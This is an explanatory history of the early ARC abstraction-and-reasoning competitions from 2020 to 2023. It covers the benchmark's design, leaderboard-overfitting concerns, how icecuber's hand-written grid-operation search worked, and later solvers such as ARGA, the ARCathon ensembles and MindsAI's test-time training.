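# The early ARC competitions and hand-built program search, 2020 to 2023

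## The ARC benchmark and the 2020 Kaggle challenge

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 grid puzzles that François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of the Keras neural-network library, published alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He meant it as a test of general intelligence in machines. In early 2020 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran the first public contest on it. An entrant with the username icecuber won with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and the program solved about 20 per cent of the unpublished puzzles that Kaggle used for scoring. Neural networks solved almost none. (The corpus has gone by the name ARC-AGI-1 since successors appeared.)

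In one of the simpler puzzles, the input grid shows a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and the output grid shows the red shape after it has slid across to touch the blue one. The solver sees a few such pairs, with the shapes in different places each time, and must then produce the output for a new input grid without being told the rule. Most people see the rule at once, but a program has to work out from the examples that the grid contains objects, that one of them moves, and that it stops when it touches the other.

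Chollet calls each such puzzle a task, and its solved examples demonstration pairs. A task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average and usually one test input, though a few tasks have two or three. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a program reads as integers. The solver has to work out the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. It gets three attempts at each test input, which Chollet thought would be enough to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the grid.

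He divided the corpus into 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. Kaggle used only 100 of the private tasks, which are the "hidden tasks" behind all the competition scores from this period. *MADIL* (2025) explains that every later ARC contest through 2024 used the same 100, while the other 100 became a "semi-private" set for testing commercial language models.

### Why the tasks had to be hidden

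ARC came out of an argument about what intelligence is. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. On this view, a high score at chess or a video game is little evidence of intelligence on its own, since a developer can produce that skill with unlimited training data or by hand-coding the relevant knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so using general abilities, but a chess program may have none, and its skill may instead reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

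A test built on this definition has to control what the solver brings to it. Chollet limited the prior knowledge in ARC to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic notions that people have from early childhood. The tasks draw on objects that hold together and collide, small numbers (up to about ten), and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation and containment. He also listed goal-directedness, though he thought it might be helpful but not strictly necessary. No task needs language or facts about the world.

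Controlling for experience is harder, because the developer has experience too. A developer who can read a task can solve it and write the solution into the program, which then passes that task without being able to solve others. Chollet therefore wanted to measure developer-aware generalization, his term for success on tasks that neither the program nor its developer has seen. The unpublished tasks were meant to enforce this in a competition. He also made most of the tasks by hand and tried to keep them different from one another. If a program had generated them, an entrant could have reverse-engineered it and solved the whole set at once.

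The evidence that people can solve ARC tasks was fairly limited in 2019. Chollet reported that at least one of three "high-IQ humans" had solved each task, which shows that the tasks are feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. *Fast and flexible* (2021), an early study of human performance on ARC, pointed out that nobody yet knew whether an average person would do much better than the Kaggle entrants.

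### The solver Chollet had in mind

Chollet did not think any existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could make progress on ARC. He suggested treating it as a program synthesis problem, in which programs are constructed automatically from a specification, here the set of demonstration pairs. He also sketched a solver that works in four steps.

1. Write a domain-specific language (DSL), a set of small operations on grids that can express the solution to any ARC task. The operations, or primitives, would encode Core Knowledge.
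2. For a given task, generate candidate programs in this language that turn every demonstration input into its output, reusing pieces of programs that worked on earlier tasks.
3. Rank the candidates by some criterion such as simplicity or likelihood.
4. Run the best three on the test input and submit their outputs.

In the red and blue example, "move the red shape down three cells" might reproduce the first demonstration pair, but it will fail on the next one, where the gap is different. "Move the red shape towards the blue shape until they touch" reproduces every pair. "Move the smaller shape towards the larger" might too, if the red shape happens to be smaller in every demonstration. Those last two programs would then both fit the demonstrations, but they may well give different outputs on the test input. The third step therefore matters, and Chollet explicitly did not expect that picking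 the simplest program that fits would be good enough. Having three guesses somewhat reduces the risk of choosing the wrong program.

He regarded the first step as the deep one, and even called it critical to progress on general AI. It is difficult because ARC has no formal boundary. A task can be anything expressible in grid pairs using only Core Knowledge, so anyone designing a DSL has to guess which operations the unseen tasks will need. The sketch also allows a much less ambitious reading, in which a programmer studies the 800 public tasks, writes many useful grid operations and has a fast computer try combinations of them.

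Chollet called his claims about what an ARC solver would imply "highly speculative", and recalled that the psychologist Allen Newell had hoped in 1973 that progress at chess would carry over to broad cognitive abilities. He warned that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts", particularly because it had only a thousand tasks and the concepts behind them might overlap. He proposed public competitions on the private tasks, reasoning that people competing for a prize would quickly find any shortcut that existed. He also intended to keep adding new tasks.

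This gave the contest two conflicting purposes, testing machine reasoning and finding flaws in the benchmark. A high score could be a sign of progress in reasoning or of a flaw in the benchmark, and the score alone would not be enough to tell which.

### The contest

The Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge opened in mid-February 2020 with $20,000 in prizes and a final deadline of 27 May. In the first week, when more than 190 teams had signed up, TechTalks (2020) quoted Ben Hamner of Kaggle calling it the site's toughest competition in a long time. Chollet did not expect anyone to solve ARC fully within ten years, but he believed that a smart and motivated person could solve 5 or 10 per cent of the hidden tasks in a few weeks. *Formal Fields* (Jacques Basaldúa, 2020), an entrant's account from that July, put the final number at almost a thousand participants.

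Entrants could submit code up to three times a day, and Kaggle ran it on the hidden tasks. The program could offer three answers for each test input. Kaggle limited running time and memory, which mattered a good deal because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In *abstract_reasoning*, the write-up of part of the third-place solution, Ilia Larchenko describes working with 24 processor threads at home and four on Kaggle. According to Basaldúa, the winner spent time optimizing multi-core C++ code.

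The search went badly for people without that kind of engineering. *Lockdown Project* (Hoagy, 2020) describes borrowing a small DSL from other entrants' public notebooks and searching for solutions with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate programs. It solved roughly eight tasks in one public set of 400, about one in the other, and none of the hidden 100. The main problem was apparently the search rather than the language, because even with a fairly small number of functions, the algorithm could not reliably find programs three or four steps long.

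No deep-learning entry scored above 1 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on a later contest. Another kind of machine learning did better: *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes a decision-tree method, restricted to tasks about cropping, that reached 7 per cent of the private tasks. Hand-built program search took the top places, and scores fell steeply below them. CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists 0.86 for eighth place and 0.97 for 54th. These look like error rates, with 1 as the worst possible score, which would fit Chollet's joke at the launch that he would be very disappointed if nobody did better than 1. If so, eighth place got about 14 per cent right and 54th place about 3 per cent.

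### Was it 20, 20.6 or 21 per cent?

Sources differ slightly on the winning score. Basaldúa reports 20 tasks out of 100. *Fast and flexible* gives 21 per cent. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, who later reran the top two programs on new tasks, also give 21 per cent in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). *ARC Prize 2024* gives 20 per cent in its text and 20.6 per cent in a chart.

Kaggle probably counted test outputs rather than tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 100 comes to 20.6 per cent. A few ARC tasks have more than one test input, so 100 tasks can have slightly more than 100 outputs, and 21 correct out of 102 is 20.6 per cent. Moskvichev and colleagues describe the winner's 21 per cent in one passage as the share of hidden tasks solved and in another as accuracy over test inputs. They also note that the number of test inputs in the hidden set was never revealed, so the figure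 of 102 is inferred from the arithmetic. Counting outputs fits with later practice, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* averages the score over all test outputs.

On this reading the three numbers hardly conflict. Rounding 20.6 to the nearest whole number gives 21, and dropping the decimal gives 20. Under Chollet's stricter rule, where a task counts only if all its outputs are right, 21 correct outputs out of 102 would mean between 19 and 21 complete tasks, so Basaldúa's 20 may also be literally correct. All three numbers are about double the top of Chollet's forecast.

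Two papers also give the wrong year for the contest, which was held in 2020. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* gives 2019, the year of the dataset, and the abstract of *The ConceptARC Benchmark* gives 2021, although its main text has the correct year.

### Tuning to the leaderboard

A more serious doubt concerns what the score measured. Kaggle competitions normally use one set of test data for the live standings during the contest and a second set, on which nobody gets feedback, for the final ranking. The ARC challenge used the same 100 tasks for both. Dipam Chakraborty, an entrant who dropped out midway, calls the lack of a second set "one major flaw" in *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, an essay on the site of the software company Weights & Biases.

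An entrant could exploit this without seeing a hidden task or meaning to cheat. Suppose someone guesses that a few of the tasks involve completing a symmetrical pattern, writes a primitive for that, and submits. If the score goes up, the guess was right and the entrant keeps the primitive; if nothing changes, they will probably remove it, because it uses up running time. Three submissions a day over roughly a hundred days allow about 300 rounds of this. By the end, the DSL has adapted to these hundred tasks and contains some knowledge that came from them through the scores. This breaks the condition for developer-aware generalization, which is that the developer knows nothing about the test.

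Chakraborty is unreliable on details. He says ARC has 300 tasks, split evenly three ways, but it has 1,000. Other sources do support his main point, though. Basaldúa made the same complaint within two months of the deadline, writing that by the end "the tasks were not really unseen". He adds that the winner had described guessing what ideas the hidden tasks might contain and building them into his language. Basaldúa and Moskvichev et al. both say that Kaggle scored entries on 100 hidden tasks, and neither mentions a further set for the final ranking, which is also consistent with Chakraborty's account. All this is hard to reconcile with Kaggle's overview, reproduced in *The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which invited entrants to build an AI that could solve reasoning tasks "it has never seen before".

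Four years later, ARC Prize (2024), the body that took over the contests, conceded part of this. It acknowledged that the private set was small, had not changed since 2019, and carried "some risk of overfitting" after about 10,000 submissions. The same post acknowledged a separate problem, that the 2020 teams had between them solved 49 per cent of the hidden tasks. The 10,000 is only an order of magnitude, since the post also counts 17,789 entries for the 2024 contest alone. It covers every contest up to that point, so we cannot use it to work out how much tuning went on in 2020 or how many points the winner gained from it. The winner probably gained something. With about a hundred outputs to predict, two or three lucky guesses about what Chollet had put in the hidden set would move a score by two or three points, and the runner-up finished only about two points behind.

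The problem would have been easy to fix, because Chollet had 200 unpublished tasks in 2020 and Kaggle used only half of them. The other 100 could have decided the final ranking. Since 2025, ARC Prize has taken roughly this approach, basing the live standings on a semi-private set and choosing the winners on a private one.

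## How icecuber's winning program worked

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, won the contest with a program that had no learned component. He wrote 142 grid operations by hand, and for each task the program tried chains of up to four, looking for one that turned every demonstration input into its output. This was the less ambitious reading of Chollet's sketch, since Wind supplied the knowledge himself and the program only searched for combinations. The runner-up's program worked in the same general way, according to Moskvichev and colleagues.

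### The operations

Wind arrived at his DSL by solving tasks himself (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, 2022). He solved 100, all from the public evaluation set, according to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*. Someone who has written code for a hundred tasks knows which steps recur, such as finding the objects or filling a hole, and can turn each into a primitive. The result was about 7,000 lines of code, according to *Solving ARC with non-procedural program induction* (Neumann and Pintér, 2023), which adds that Wind credited his success partly to having a larger and faster set of transformations than other people had.

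The figure of 142 somewhat overstates the variety, because it counts variants of 42 underlying functions. "Erase a colour", for instance, counts as ten operations, one for each colour in ARC. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee later adapted many of the functions for their own DSL, and their list gives a good idea of what Wind's functions could do.

| Kind of operation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Separate a grid into its objects, its colours, its rows or its columns |
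| Selecting | Pick the object with the most coloured cells, or the one that differs from all the others |
| Cropping and compressing | Cut out part of a grid; delete any row or column that repeats an earlier one |
| Turning | Rotate or reflect the grid |
| Recolouring | Erase one colour; keep only one colour; give each black cell the colour of its nearest neighbour |
| Drawing | Fill the inside of a closed shape; draw a border around an object; join up objects of the same colour |
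| Combining | Lay a list of grids on top of one another, from largest to smallest |

Some of these require decisions about how to read a grid. To split a grid into objects, the program needs a definition of an object, usually a patch of cells that touch each other. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that recognizing an object in ARC can depend on context. Splitting a grid this way would break up an object that has a gap in it or lies partly behind another.

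Every operation is also unary, meaning it takes one input, either a grid or a list of grids that an earlier operation made by splitting a grid. No operation takes two separately computed grids, a restriction that is important for the search.

### Building up a store of grids

Before searching, the program renames the colours in the task according to a standard scheme and predicts the size of the output grid. It then gathers all the task's inputs, including the test input, into one record, which Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call a piece. A task with three demonstration pairs and one test input starts as a piece containing four grids.

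1. Apply every operation to the starting piece. Each operation acts on all four grids at once, and the four results form a new piece.
2. Compare each new piece with the ones already in the store, and keep it only if it is different.
3. Apply every operation to the pieces that remain, and repeat until the chains reach the depth limit, which was four operations at most.
4. Compare every stored piece with the demonstration outputs. If all the demonstration grids in a piece are right, its test grid is a candidate answer.

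The store is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Each node is a piece, and each arrow is the operation that turns one piece into another. Several arrows can lead to the same node, so the program needs only one copy of a piece however many chains produce it. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original grid. The program detects the duplicate and explores no further from there.

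Removing a duplicate early saves a lot of work because the program also skips everything it would have built from that duplicate. If a task uses three colours, counting black, seven of the ten "erase a colour" operations do nothing, and the program can drop their results after the first step. Each of the seven would otherwise have started 2,863,288 four-operation chains.

Storing grids instead of programs also lets the search extend a chain from three operations to four by applying one operation to a grid it already has, without rerunning the first three.

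### A small task worked by hand

In this invented task, the rule is "crop the largest object, then mirror it". Letters stand for colours and dots for black cells. The last column gives the outputs for both demonstration pairs and the output the solver has to find for the test input.

```
          Input          Objects        Largest    Mirrored

Pair 1    R . . . . .    R .     B      R .        . R
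          R . . . B .    R .     B      R .        . R
          R R . . B .    R R            R R        R R
          . . . . . .

Pair 2    . . . . . .    G G G   R      G G G      G G G
          G G G . . .    G . .          G . .      . . G
          G . . . R .
          . . . . . .

Test      . . . Y Y .    B    Y Y       Y Y        Y Y
          B . . Y . .    B    Y .       Y .        . Y
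          B . . Y . .         Y .       Y .        . Y
          . . . . . .
```

In a simplified version of Wind's DSL, where splitting also crops each object to its own small grid, three operations are enough: split into objects, select the one with the most coloured cells, and reflect left to right. The program doesn't prioritise this chain. It tries the chain at depth three, along with millions of others, and finds that the outputs match the demonstration grids.

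Another chain reflects the whole grid first, then splits it and selects the largest object. It gives the same result on all three inputs, so the program merges the two.

A third chain splits the input into objects, selects the one *furthest left*, and reflects it. This fits the demonstrations just as well, because the largest object happens to be the leftmost one in both pairs. In the test input, the leftmost object is the small blue bar, so this chain gives the following wrong answer.

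```
B
B
```

The program doesn't merge this piece with the correct one, because each piece includes the test input from the start and these two differ in the test grid. It merges programs that agree on the test input into one candidate, so together they use up only one guess.

Wind's program then ranked the surviving candidates by what Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe only as "a complexity heuristic", and submitted the top three. Our two candidates each use three operations, so any measure based on length would leave them tied, and nothing in the demonstrations favours size over position. With three guesses, the program can submit both and still get the task right. The ranking would have mattered more if four or more different answers had survived.

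The example also shows why it helps to rename the colours. The largest object is red in the first pair, green in the second and yellow in the test, so no operation that refers to a fixed colour can always select it. If the renaming made the most common non-black colour number 1 in every grid, "keep only colour 1" would work.

### Stacking pieces

Many ARC tasks require combining two partial results in one grid. For example, a task's output might be the input with a blue border added around each object. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee list an operation that draws blue borders, but its result contains only the border. The store would then hold the border in one piece and the original objects in another, and no unary operation could combine them.

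For these cases Wind wrote a second procedure, the greedy stacker, which the program used when no single piece matched the demonstrations. It chooses a random subset of the demonstration pairs and looks for the piece closest to their outputs, measured by Hamming distance, the number of cells in which two grids differ. Then it repeatedly adds the piece that best accounts for the cells still unexplained, laying the pieces over each other with some cells transparent. In the border task it might start with the original objects, which leave only the border cells wrong, and then add the piece that contains the border.

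The stacker works partly backwards from the outputs, looking for pieces that would supply what is missing. The first stage, by contrast, applies every operation and checks afterwards whether any result is useful. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee recommended adding the stacker's approach to their own solver.

If Wind had written ordinary operations that take two grids, there would have been up to about 50 trillion pairs to try, because the store held up to ten million pieces. The stacker instead goes through the store once for each layer it adds, so a three-layer stack takes up to about 30 million comparisons per attempt.

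A greedy method picks the piece that looks best at each step, so it may miss a combination in which no single piece looks good. The program also combined pieces only after the enumeration had finished, so it could overlay two shapes but could not then fill in the holes that the overlap created, unless one of the primitives happened to cover that case. When it found no solution, it submitted a default prediction.

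### Why the chains were so short

*Formal Fields* also describes the winner's programs as four instructions long. Their length is limited because the number of possible chains grows quickly with each step. With 142 operations to choose from at each step, there are 142 × 142 = 20,164 chains of length two, and each further step multiplies the number by 142. The times below assume that a computer can produce a million pieces a second, a round number for illustration and not a measurement of Wind's code.

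| Chain length | Number of chains | Time for one task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 20,164 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2,863,288 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 406,586,896 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 57,735,339,232 | 16 hours |
| 6 | about 8.2 trillion | 95 days |

These are the numbers before the program merges duplicates. Merging helps a lot, since ten million pieces is only about a fortieth of the number of possible chains up to length four, though memory and time limits may account for some of the difference. Neither merging nor faster hardware removes the problem. The remaining pieces still multiply at each step, and without merging, a computer would have to be 142 times faster to search one step deeper in the same time.

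The search also runs out of memory. If a piece contains four grids of 100 cells and each cell takes one byte, ten million pieces fill 4 gigabytes. On the same assumptions, storing every chain of length five would take about 23,000 gigabytes.

The program therefore could not solve a task that needed six or seven of Wind's operations in a row, even if all of them were in the DSL. (Stacking relaxes this limit a little, since each layer can be the result of its own chain.) But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If an author notices that some sequence of three operations is often useful, they can write it as a single primitive, and a six-step solution becomes a four-step one. Going from 142 operations to 143 adds less than 3 per cent to the number of four-step chains, whereas searching one step deeper multiplies the number by 142.

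In the task where a red shape slides across to a blue one, the solution is perhaps two or three operations long if the DSL has a primitive for "slide until you hit something". If it has only "move one cell to the right", a shape five cells away needs five operations, and that chain would still fail on a pair with a different distance because it can't repeat a step until some condition holds. The programmer has to build any loop or conditional into a primitive.

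I suspect this is a large part of why Wind did so well.

Solving a hundred tasks by hand would have given him a good sense of which compound steps to turn into primitives. Each such primitive saved a step, which mattered because the search could only go a limited number of steps deep. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe the trade-off in choosing primitives from their experience designing a DSL. If the primitives are too specialized, some tasks become impossible to express, and if they are too elementary, the solutions become too long to find.

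### What the program found and what Wind supplied

When a single chain solves a task, the program has found only which operations to use and in what order. That can be written as four numbers between 1 and 142, which is less than 29 bits of information. Wind supplied the definition of an object, the properties worth selecting by, the depth limit, the stacker, and the rule for preferring one candidate over another. None of these changed as the program ran, so it did not get better with more tasks.

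The program still had to find the combinations itself. Wind had not seen the hidden tasks, so he could not have written their solutions in advance, and he could not have searched 400 million chains by hand for one that fit the demonstrations. For about a fifth of the hidden tasks, operations he had written with other puzzles in mind were enough.

The program did much better on the public tasks. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee reran it, it solved 209 of the 400 training tasks (52 per cent) and 160 of the 400 evaluation tasks (40 per cent). They suggest that the evaluation score is partly due to Wind having based the DSL on 100 of those same tasks. In *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, Ferré (2021) says that developers should look only at the training tasks and keep the evaluation tasks for measuring generalization. By that standard, the 40 per cent score is a poor measure of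 how the program handles tasks that were new to its author.

Excluding the 100 tasks that Wind had worked through by hand gives a rough correction to the public score. If the search solved all 100, it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20 per cent, which is almost exactly its score on the hidden set. If it missed some of the 100, its success rate on the other 300 was higher. This is only weak evidence that tuning to the leaderboard did not inflate the winning score by much, because Wind may have looked at many more public tasks than he solved by hand, and the hidden tasks may have been harder.

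Ferré calls the result remarkable but doubts that brute-force search over hand-made transformations can scale to larger sets of tasks. He also quotes Wind on whether the program was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI): "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

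## Rival solvers, combined programs and the ARCathons, 2020 to 2023

Wind won the 2020 contest narrowly. The second- and third-place programs each solved 19 of the 100 hidden tasks, according to *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a community list of solvers. Both also combined hand-written grid operations, but their operations and search methods differed, so the programs solved partly different tasks. This let people raise the record over the next three years mostly by running old programs together.

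### Second and third place

Alejandro de Miquel, Roderic Guigó and Yuji Ariyasu came second with about 50 operations, which a genetic algorithm combined into programs. Wind's program built every chain up to a fixed depth, whereas a genetic algorithm scores its candidates and mostly tries variations of the best ones. In the invented task "crop the largest object, then mirror it", cropping alone gives grids of the right size with half their cells correct, so the algorithm would probably keep that step and soon try mirroring the result. This lets it find longer programs, but it may discard a necessary first step if that step makes the grid look less like the answer.

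Hoagy's genetic algorithm had solved none of the hidden tasks, so this kind of search alone can't explain the team's second place. Their choice of operations presumably mattered a lot, and *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* mentions that their program also had a preprocessing stage.

Ilia Larchenko and Vlad Golubev came third. In his half of the program, Larchenko described colours by their role in the grid, for example "the most common colour" or "the colour of the grid lines". (For the same reason, Wind had renamed the colours before the search.) Larchenko also used blocks, which are grids derived from the input, such as its left half or its largest connected shape, and masks, which mark each cell as in or out.

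He then wrote 32 "predictors", each a template for one type of task. One joins blocks together like a jigsaw, another fills in the covered cells of a mosaic, and another connects dots of a particular colour. For each demonstration pair, a predictor lists all the template settings that give the right output, then keeps those that work for every pair. The search is small because the template already contains most of the solution. When connecting dots, for instance, the main unknown is which dots to connect.

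Larchenko could also tell a predictor to ignore some demonstration pairs, in case one contained a mistake or the task mixed two kinds of example. His half solved 138 training tasks and 96 public evaluation tasks, compared with 209 and 160 for Wind's program.

### Why combining programs worked

An ensemble of the first- and second-place programs solved about 31 per cent of the hidden tasks, ten points more than Wind's program alone. The two programs' separate scores add up to 40, so at most about nine tasks were solved by both. The overlap may be smaller, because the programs had to share the same few guesses and the ensemble may have dropped some correct answers. An ensemble of the first- and third-place programs solved 29 tasks, so by the same arithmetic those two had at most 11 in common.

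If success on each task were random, two programs with these scores would have about four solved tasks in common. The real overlap could be about twice that, which is unsurprising because some ARC tasks are easier than others for any program. Still, the other program had not solved about half of the tasks that the second-place program solved.

The likely reason is that each program could only solve the kinds of task its author had thought of. If a DSL has no way to repair a mosaic, searching it for longer won't help much, whereas another program with a template for mosaics may solve the task almost immediately. An ensemble pools these abilities by combining only the programs' finished answers, so it still can't solve a task that needs one of Wind's operations followed by one of Larchenko's.

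### ARGA

Xu, Khalil and Sanner tried to make the search more efficient. Their solver, ARGA (Abstract Reasoning with Graph Abstractions), first turns each grid into a graph in which every node is an object and edges join objects that share a row or column. It then searches for operations on whole objects, such as "recolour every object of size six" or "move every red object up until it hits something".

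ARGA can also try several definitions of an object. In one task, red columns move up until they hit a blue shape, and columns that touch each other move different distances. A program that treats touching red cells as one object can't express this rule. ARGA has a second definition that joins cells only vertically, so each column is a separate object.

The search works as follows.

1. Compare the demonstration inputs and outputs to find constraints. If no grey object changes position, for example, drop every operation that would move a grey object.
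2. Apply the remaining operations, and merge any results that are identical.
3. Continue from whichever result is closest to the demonstration outputs, cell by cell.
4. If one definition of an object keeps giving worse results, set it aside for a while.

Xu and colleagues compared ARGA with Wind's program on 160 tasks about recolouring, moving or extending objects. They let Wind's program run without the contest's time limit and used only its top-ranked answer. A node in the table is one distinct intermediate result, and the averages cover only the tasks that each program solved.

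| Program and tasks | Fitted every demonstration | Right on the test | Average nodes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGA, 31 movement tasks | 18 | 17 | 3,830 | 90 seconds |
| Wind's program, 31 movement tasks | 21 | 15 | 2,176,778 | 62 seconds |
| ARGA, all 160 tasks | 63 | 57 | 7,505 | 179 seconds |
| Wind's program, all 160 tasks | 79 | 64 | 2,249,925 | 77 seconds |

ARGA explored about 570 times fewer nodes than Wind's program on the movement tasks and 300 times fewer overall. It was still slower, because it spent about 24 milliseconds on each node and Wind's program spent about 0.03. Xu and colleagues point out that they wrote ARGA in Python, while Wind used C++, a much faster language. Some of the difference probably also comes from handling graphs and checking constraints. The experiment still shows that a program can find many of these solutions while examining far fewer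 candidates.

The movement tasks also show a difference in false fits, meaning programs that reproduce the demonstrations and then fail on the test input. ARGA had one false fit out of 18. Wind's program had at least six out of 21, and at least 20 out of 79 across all the tasks. (These are minimums because it sometimes got the test right without fitting every demonstration. On recolouring tasks it fitted 23 and got 28 right.)

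A search that tries two million candidates against three or so examples has many chances to find one that fits by accident. ARGA tries fewer candidates, and all of them act on objects, which these tasks are usually about. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Wind's program, which had three guesses in the contest and may have ranked the right answer second or third in some of the 20 cases.

The overall totals are unfair in the other direction. Xu and colleagues built ARGA's DSL, which had only four basic filters and 11 transformations, from part of the 160 tasks. By their count, Wind had solved 200 ARC tasks by hand (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee say 100). ARGA came within seven tasks of his program with a much smaller language. But the 160 tasks were chosen to suit an object-based solver, so the result is weak evidence of how ARGA would have done on the hidden set.

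### Learning new operations and searching backwards

Alford, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*, complained that the Kaggle entries all essentially relied on brute-force search and ARC-specific tricks, "without any substantial learning". They tried two alternatives.

The first was to have the program build its own primitives. Wind had noticed useful sequences of steps and written them as single operations. Alford and colleagues used DreamCoder for this, an existing program-synthesis system that looks for repeated patterns in its solutions and turns them into new operations. They started it with five operations and 36 symmetry tasks, of which it solved 16 at first. It then learned, for example, that two rotations followed by a vertical flip make a horizontal flip, which it could use as a single step. By the last round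 it solved 22 tasks.

This was progress on the problem of program length, since some later solutions would have taken too long to find with the original five operations. But the tasks were closely related and the starting operations suited them. Alford and colleagues also thought that DreamCoder's guidance about what to try next was too weak for ARC as a whole.

Their second alternative was to search from both ends. This can help in a puzzle they used as a test, where the aim is to reach a target number from 2 using only "add one" and "double". If the target is 7, working forwards involves two choices at every step, with no obvious way to choose. Working backwards is easy because 7 is odd, so the last step must have added one to 6. Then 6 is double 3, and 3 is 2 plus one. The same idea applies to grids. If the output is two grids side by side and the program already has the left one, it can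 work out the right one and make that its new target.

A neural network chose which operation to apply and in which direction. On the number puzzle, the two-way search solved every held-out example, while a forward-only version solved none. On 18 ARC symmetry tasks, each version solved 14.

Those ARC tasks may have been too simple for the backward steps to matter, because the program had just six operations. Backward search may also be less useful on grids, where many operations destroy information. If a program crops an object out of a grid, the rest of the grid can't be recovered from the output. Alford and colleagues had not yet extended the method to a DSL that could handle ARC in general, so in 2021 neither learned operations nor two-way search competed with Wind's program.

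### Lab42 and the first ARCathon

The next public contests came from Davos, Switzerland. During the World Economic Forum in May 2022, Lab42 (2022) announced a new laboratory devoted to human-level AI, under the Swiss entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann. Lab42 invited people from around the world to enter an "ARC-2 Challenge", named Chollet as its originator, and promised to carve the names of the most successful entrants in stone in the Swiss Alps. The Mindfire Foundation ran the laboratory, which opened that July.

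Lab42's *What is ARC?* invited the public to write new tasks for a second corpus, ARC 2, and said that Chollet and Lab42 would hold a yearly contest on it until a program solved over 90 per cent of its private tasks. The 2022 and 2023 contests, which Lab42 called ARCathons, instead reused the 100 hidden tasks from 2020, so any knowledge of those tasks that the 2020 programs contained was still useful.

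Each ARCathon had $100,000 in prizes, five times as much as the Kaggle contest, according to *ARC Prize 2024*. The first drew 118 teams from 47 countries, and ARC Prize names Michael Hodel as the winner. *Lab42* (2023), an article in the Davos newspaper Davoser Zeitung, says that the winners were chosen on 19 January 2023. It describes the first-place winner as a student at ETH Zurich and lists Mirus, a Davos software company, second and a Danish iOS developer third. Vanderbilt University reports that James Ainooson tied for fourth with a program-search method built around his own language for image operations.

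None of these entries seems to have beaten the old programs. The newspaper reports that a combination of existing solutions held the previous record of 29 per cent, and that Lab42 and the winner passed 30 per cent only after the contest, with another such combination. *Awesome ARC* lists an ensemble by Hodel that solved 31 hidden tasks, which may be this later combination.

### Hodel's language

Hodel is better known for a DSL called arc-dsl. He wanted it to express a solution to any ARC task using a fairly small number of general-purpose operations, according to mdda's notes to an adapted version, *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*. To show that this was feasible, Hodel wrote programs in it for all 400 training tasks.

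Santilli, in *arc-dsl*, notes that Hodel's published code contains the language and these handmade solutions but apparently no program to search for new ones. According to *Awesome ARC*, a search with the language solved only 6 of the 100 hidden tasks. If that search was Hodel's ARCathon entry, 6 per cent was enough to win in 2022.

The gap between 400 out of 400 and 6 out of 100 arises because Hodel had already worked out the rule when he wrote each solution and only had to translate it into his language. A search program isn't given the rule, so it has to find the right program among all the others of that length. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, which also limited Wind's program to four operations.

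General-purpose operations make this worse, because solutions written in them tend to be longer. Wind's language could probably express solutions to far fewer ARC tasks than Hodel's, but Wind's program had time to find them.

The low score may have other causes. The hidden tasks are harder than the training tasks, and a language that can express all 400 training solutions may not cover the hidden ones. It is also unclear how much effort went into the search. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with *ARC Prize 2024*, which names Hodel's DSL as the main example of better languages improving program search in these years. The visible improvement on the hidden tasks came from ensembles.

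### MindsAI and the 2023 contest

The second ARCathon drew more than 265 teams from 65 countries and ended in a tie between Team SM and MindsAI. ARC Prize reports that both teams scored 30 per cent on the hidden tasks. Team SM was Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia, and *Awesome ARC* lists Kazeminia's 2023 program as an ensemble. MindsAI, led by Jack Cole with Mohamed Osman, used a neural network.

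Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, describe a later, more developed form of the method. They start with a language model, write each grid as a string of numbers, and train the model on a large collection of ARC-like tasks. The model produces the output grid directly, without writing a program first. Test-time training set their approach apart from earlier neural networks. The model keeps learning from the demonstration pairs of each hidden task before it answers.

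Suppose a hidden task has three demonstration pairs. The system hides one pair's output and has the model predict it from the other two. The correct answer is known, so this is an ordinary training example. Any of the three pairs can be the one to predict, in any of eight rotations and reflections, with the other two pairs in either order. That makes 48 practice tasks, and shuffling the colours makes many more. After a short round of training on these, the model attempts the real test input.

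It also attempts rotated and reflected versions of the test, turns the answers back to the original orientation, and submits the most common ones. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so an answer that keeps coming up is more likely to be right.

Cole and Osman measured the effect on the hidden tasks, with two hours on a single graphics processor and two guesses per task. Their fully trained model scored 5 per cent by itself, 13 per cent with voting, and 39 per cent with voting and test-time training. These figures are for a later system than the 2023 entry, which Cole and Osman call an early version. Most of the score fairly clearly came from adapting to each task, since the same model without that step scored well below Wind's program.

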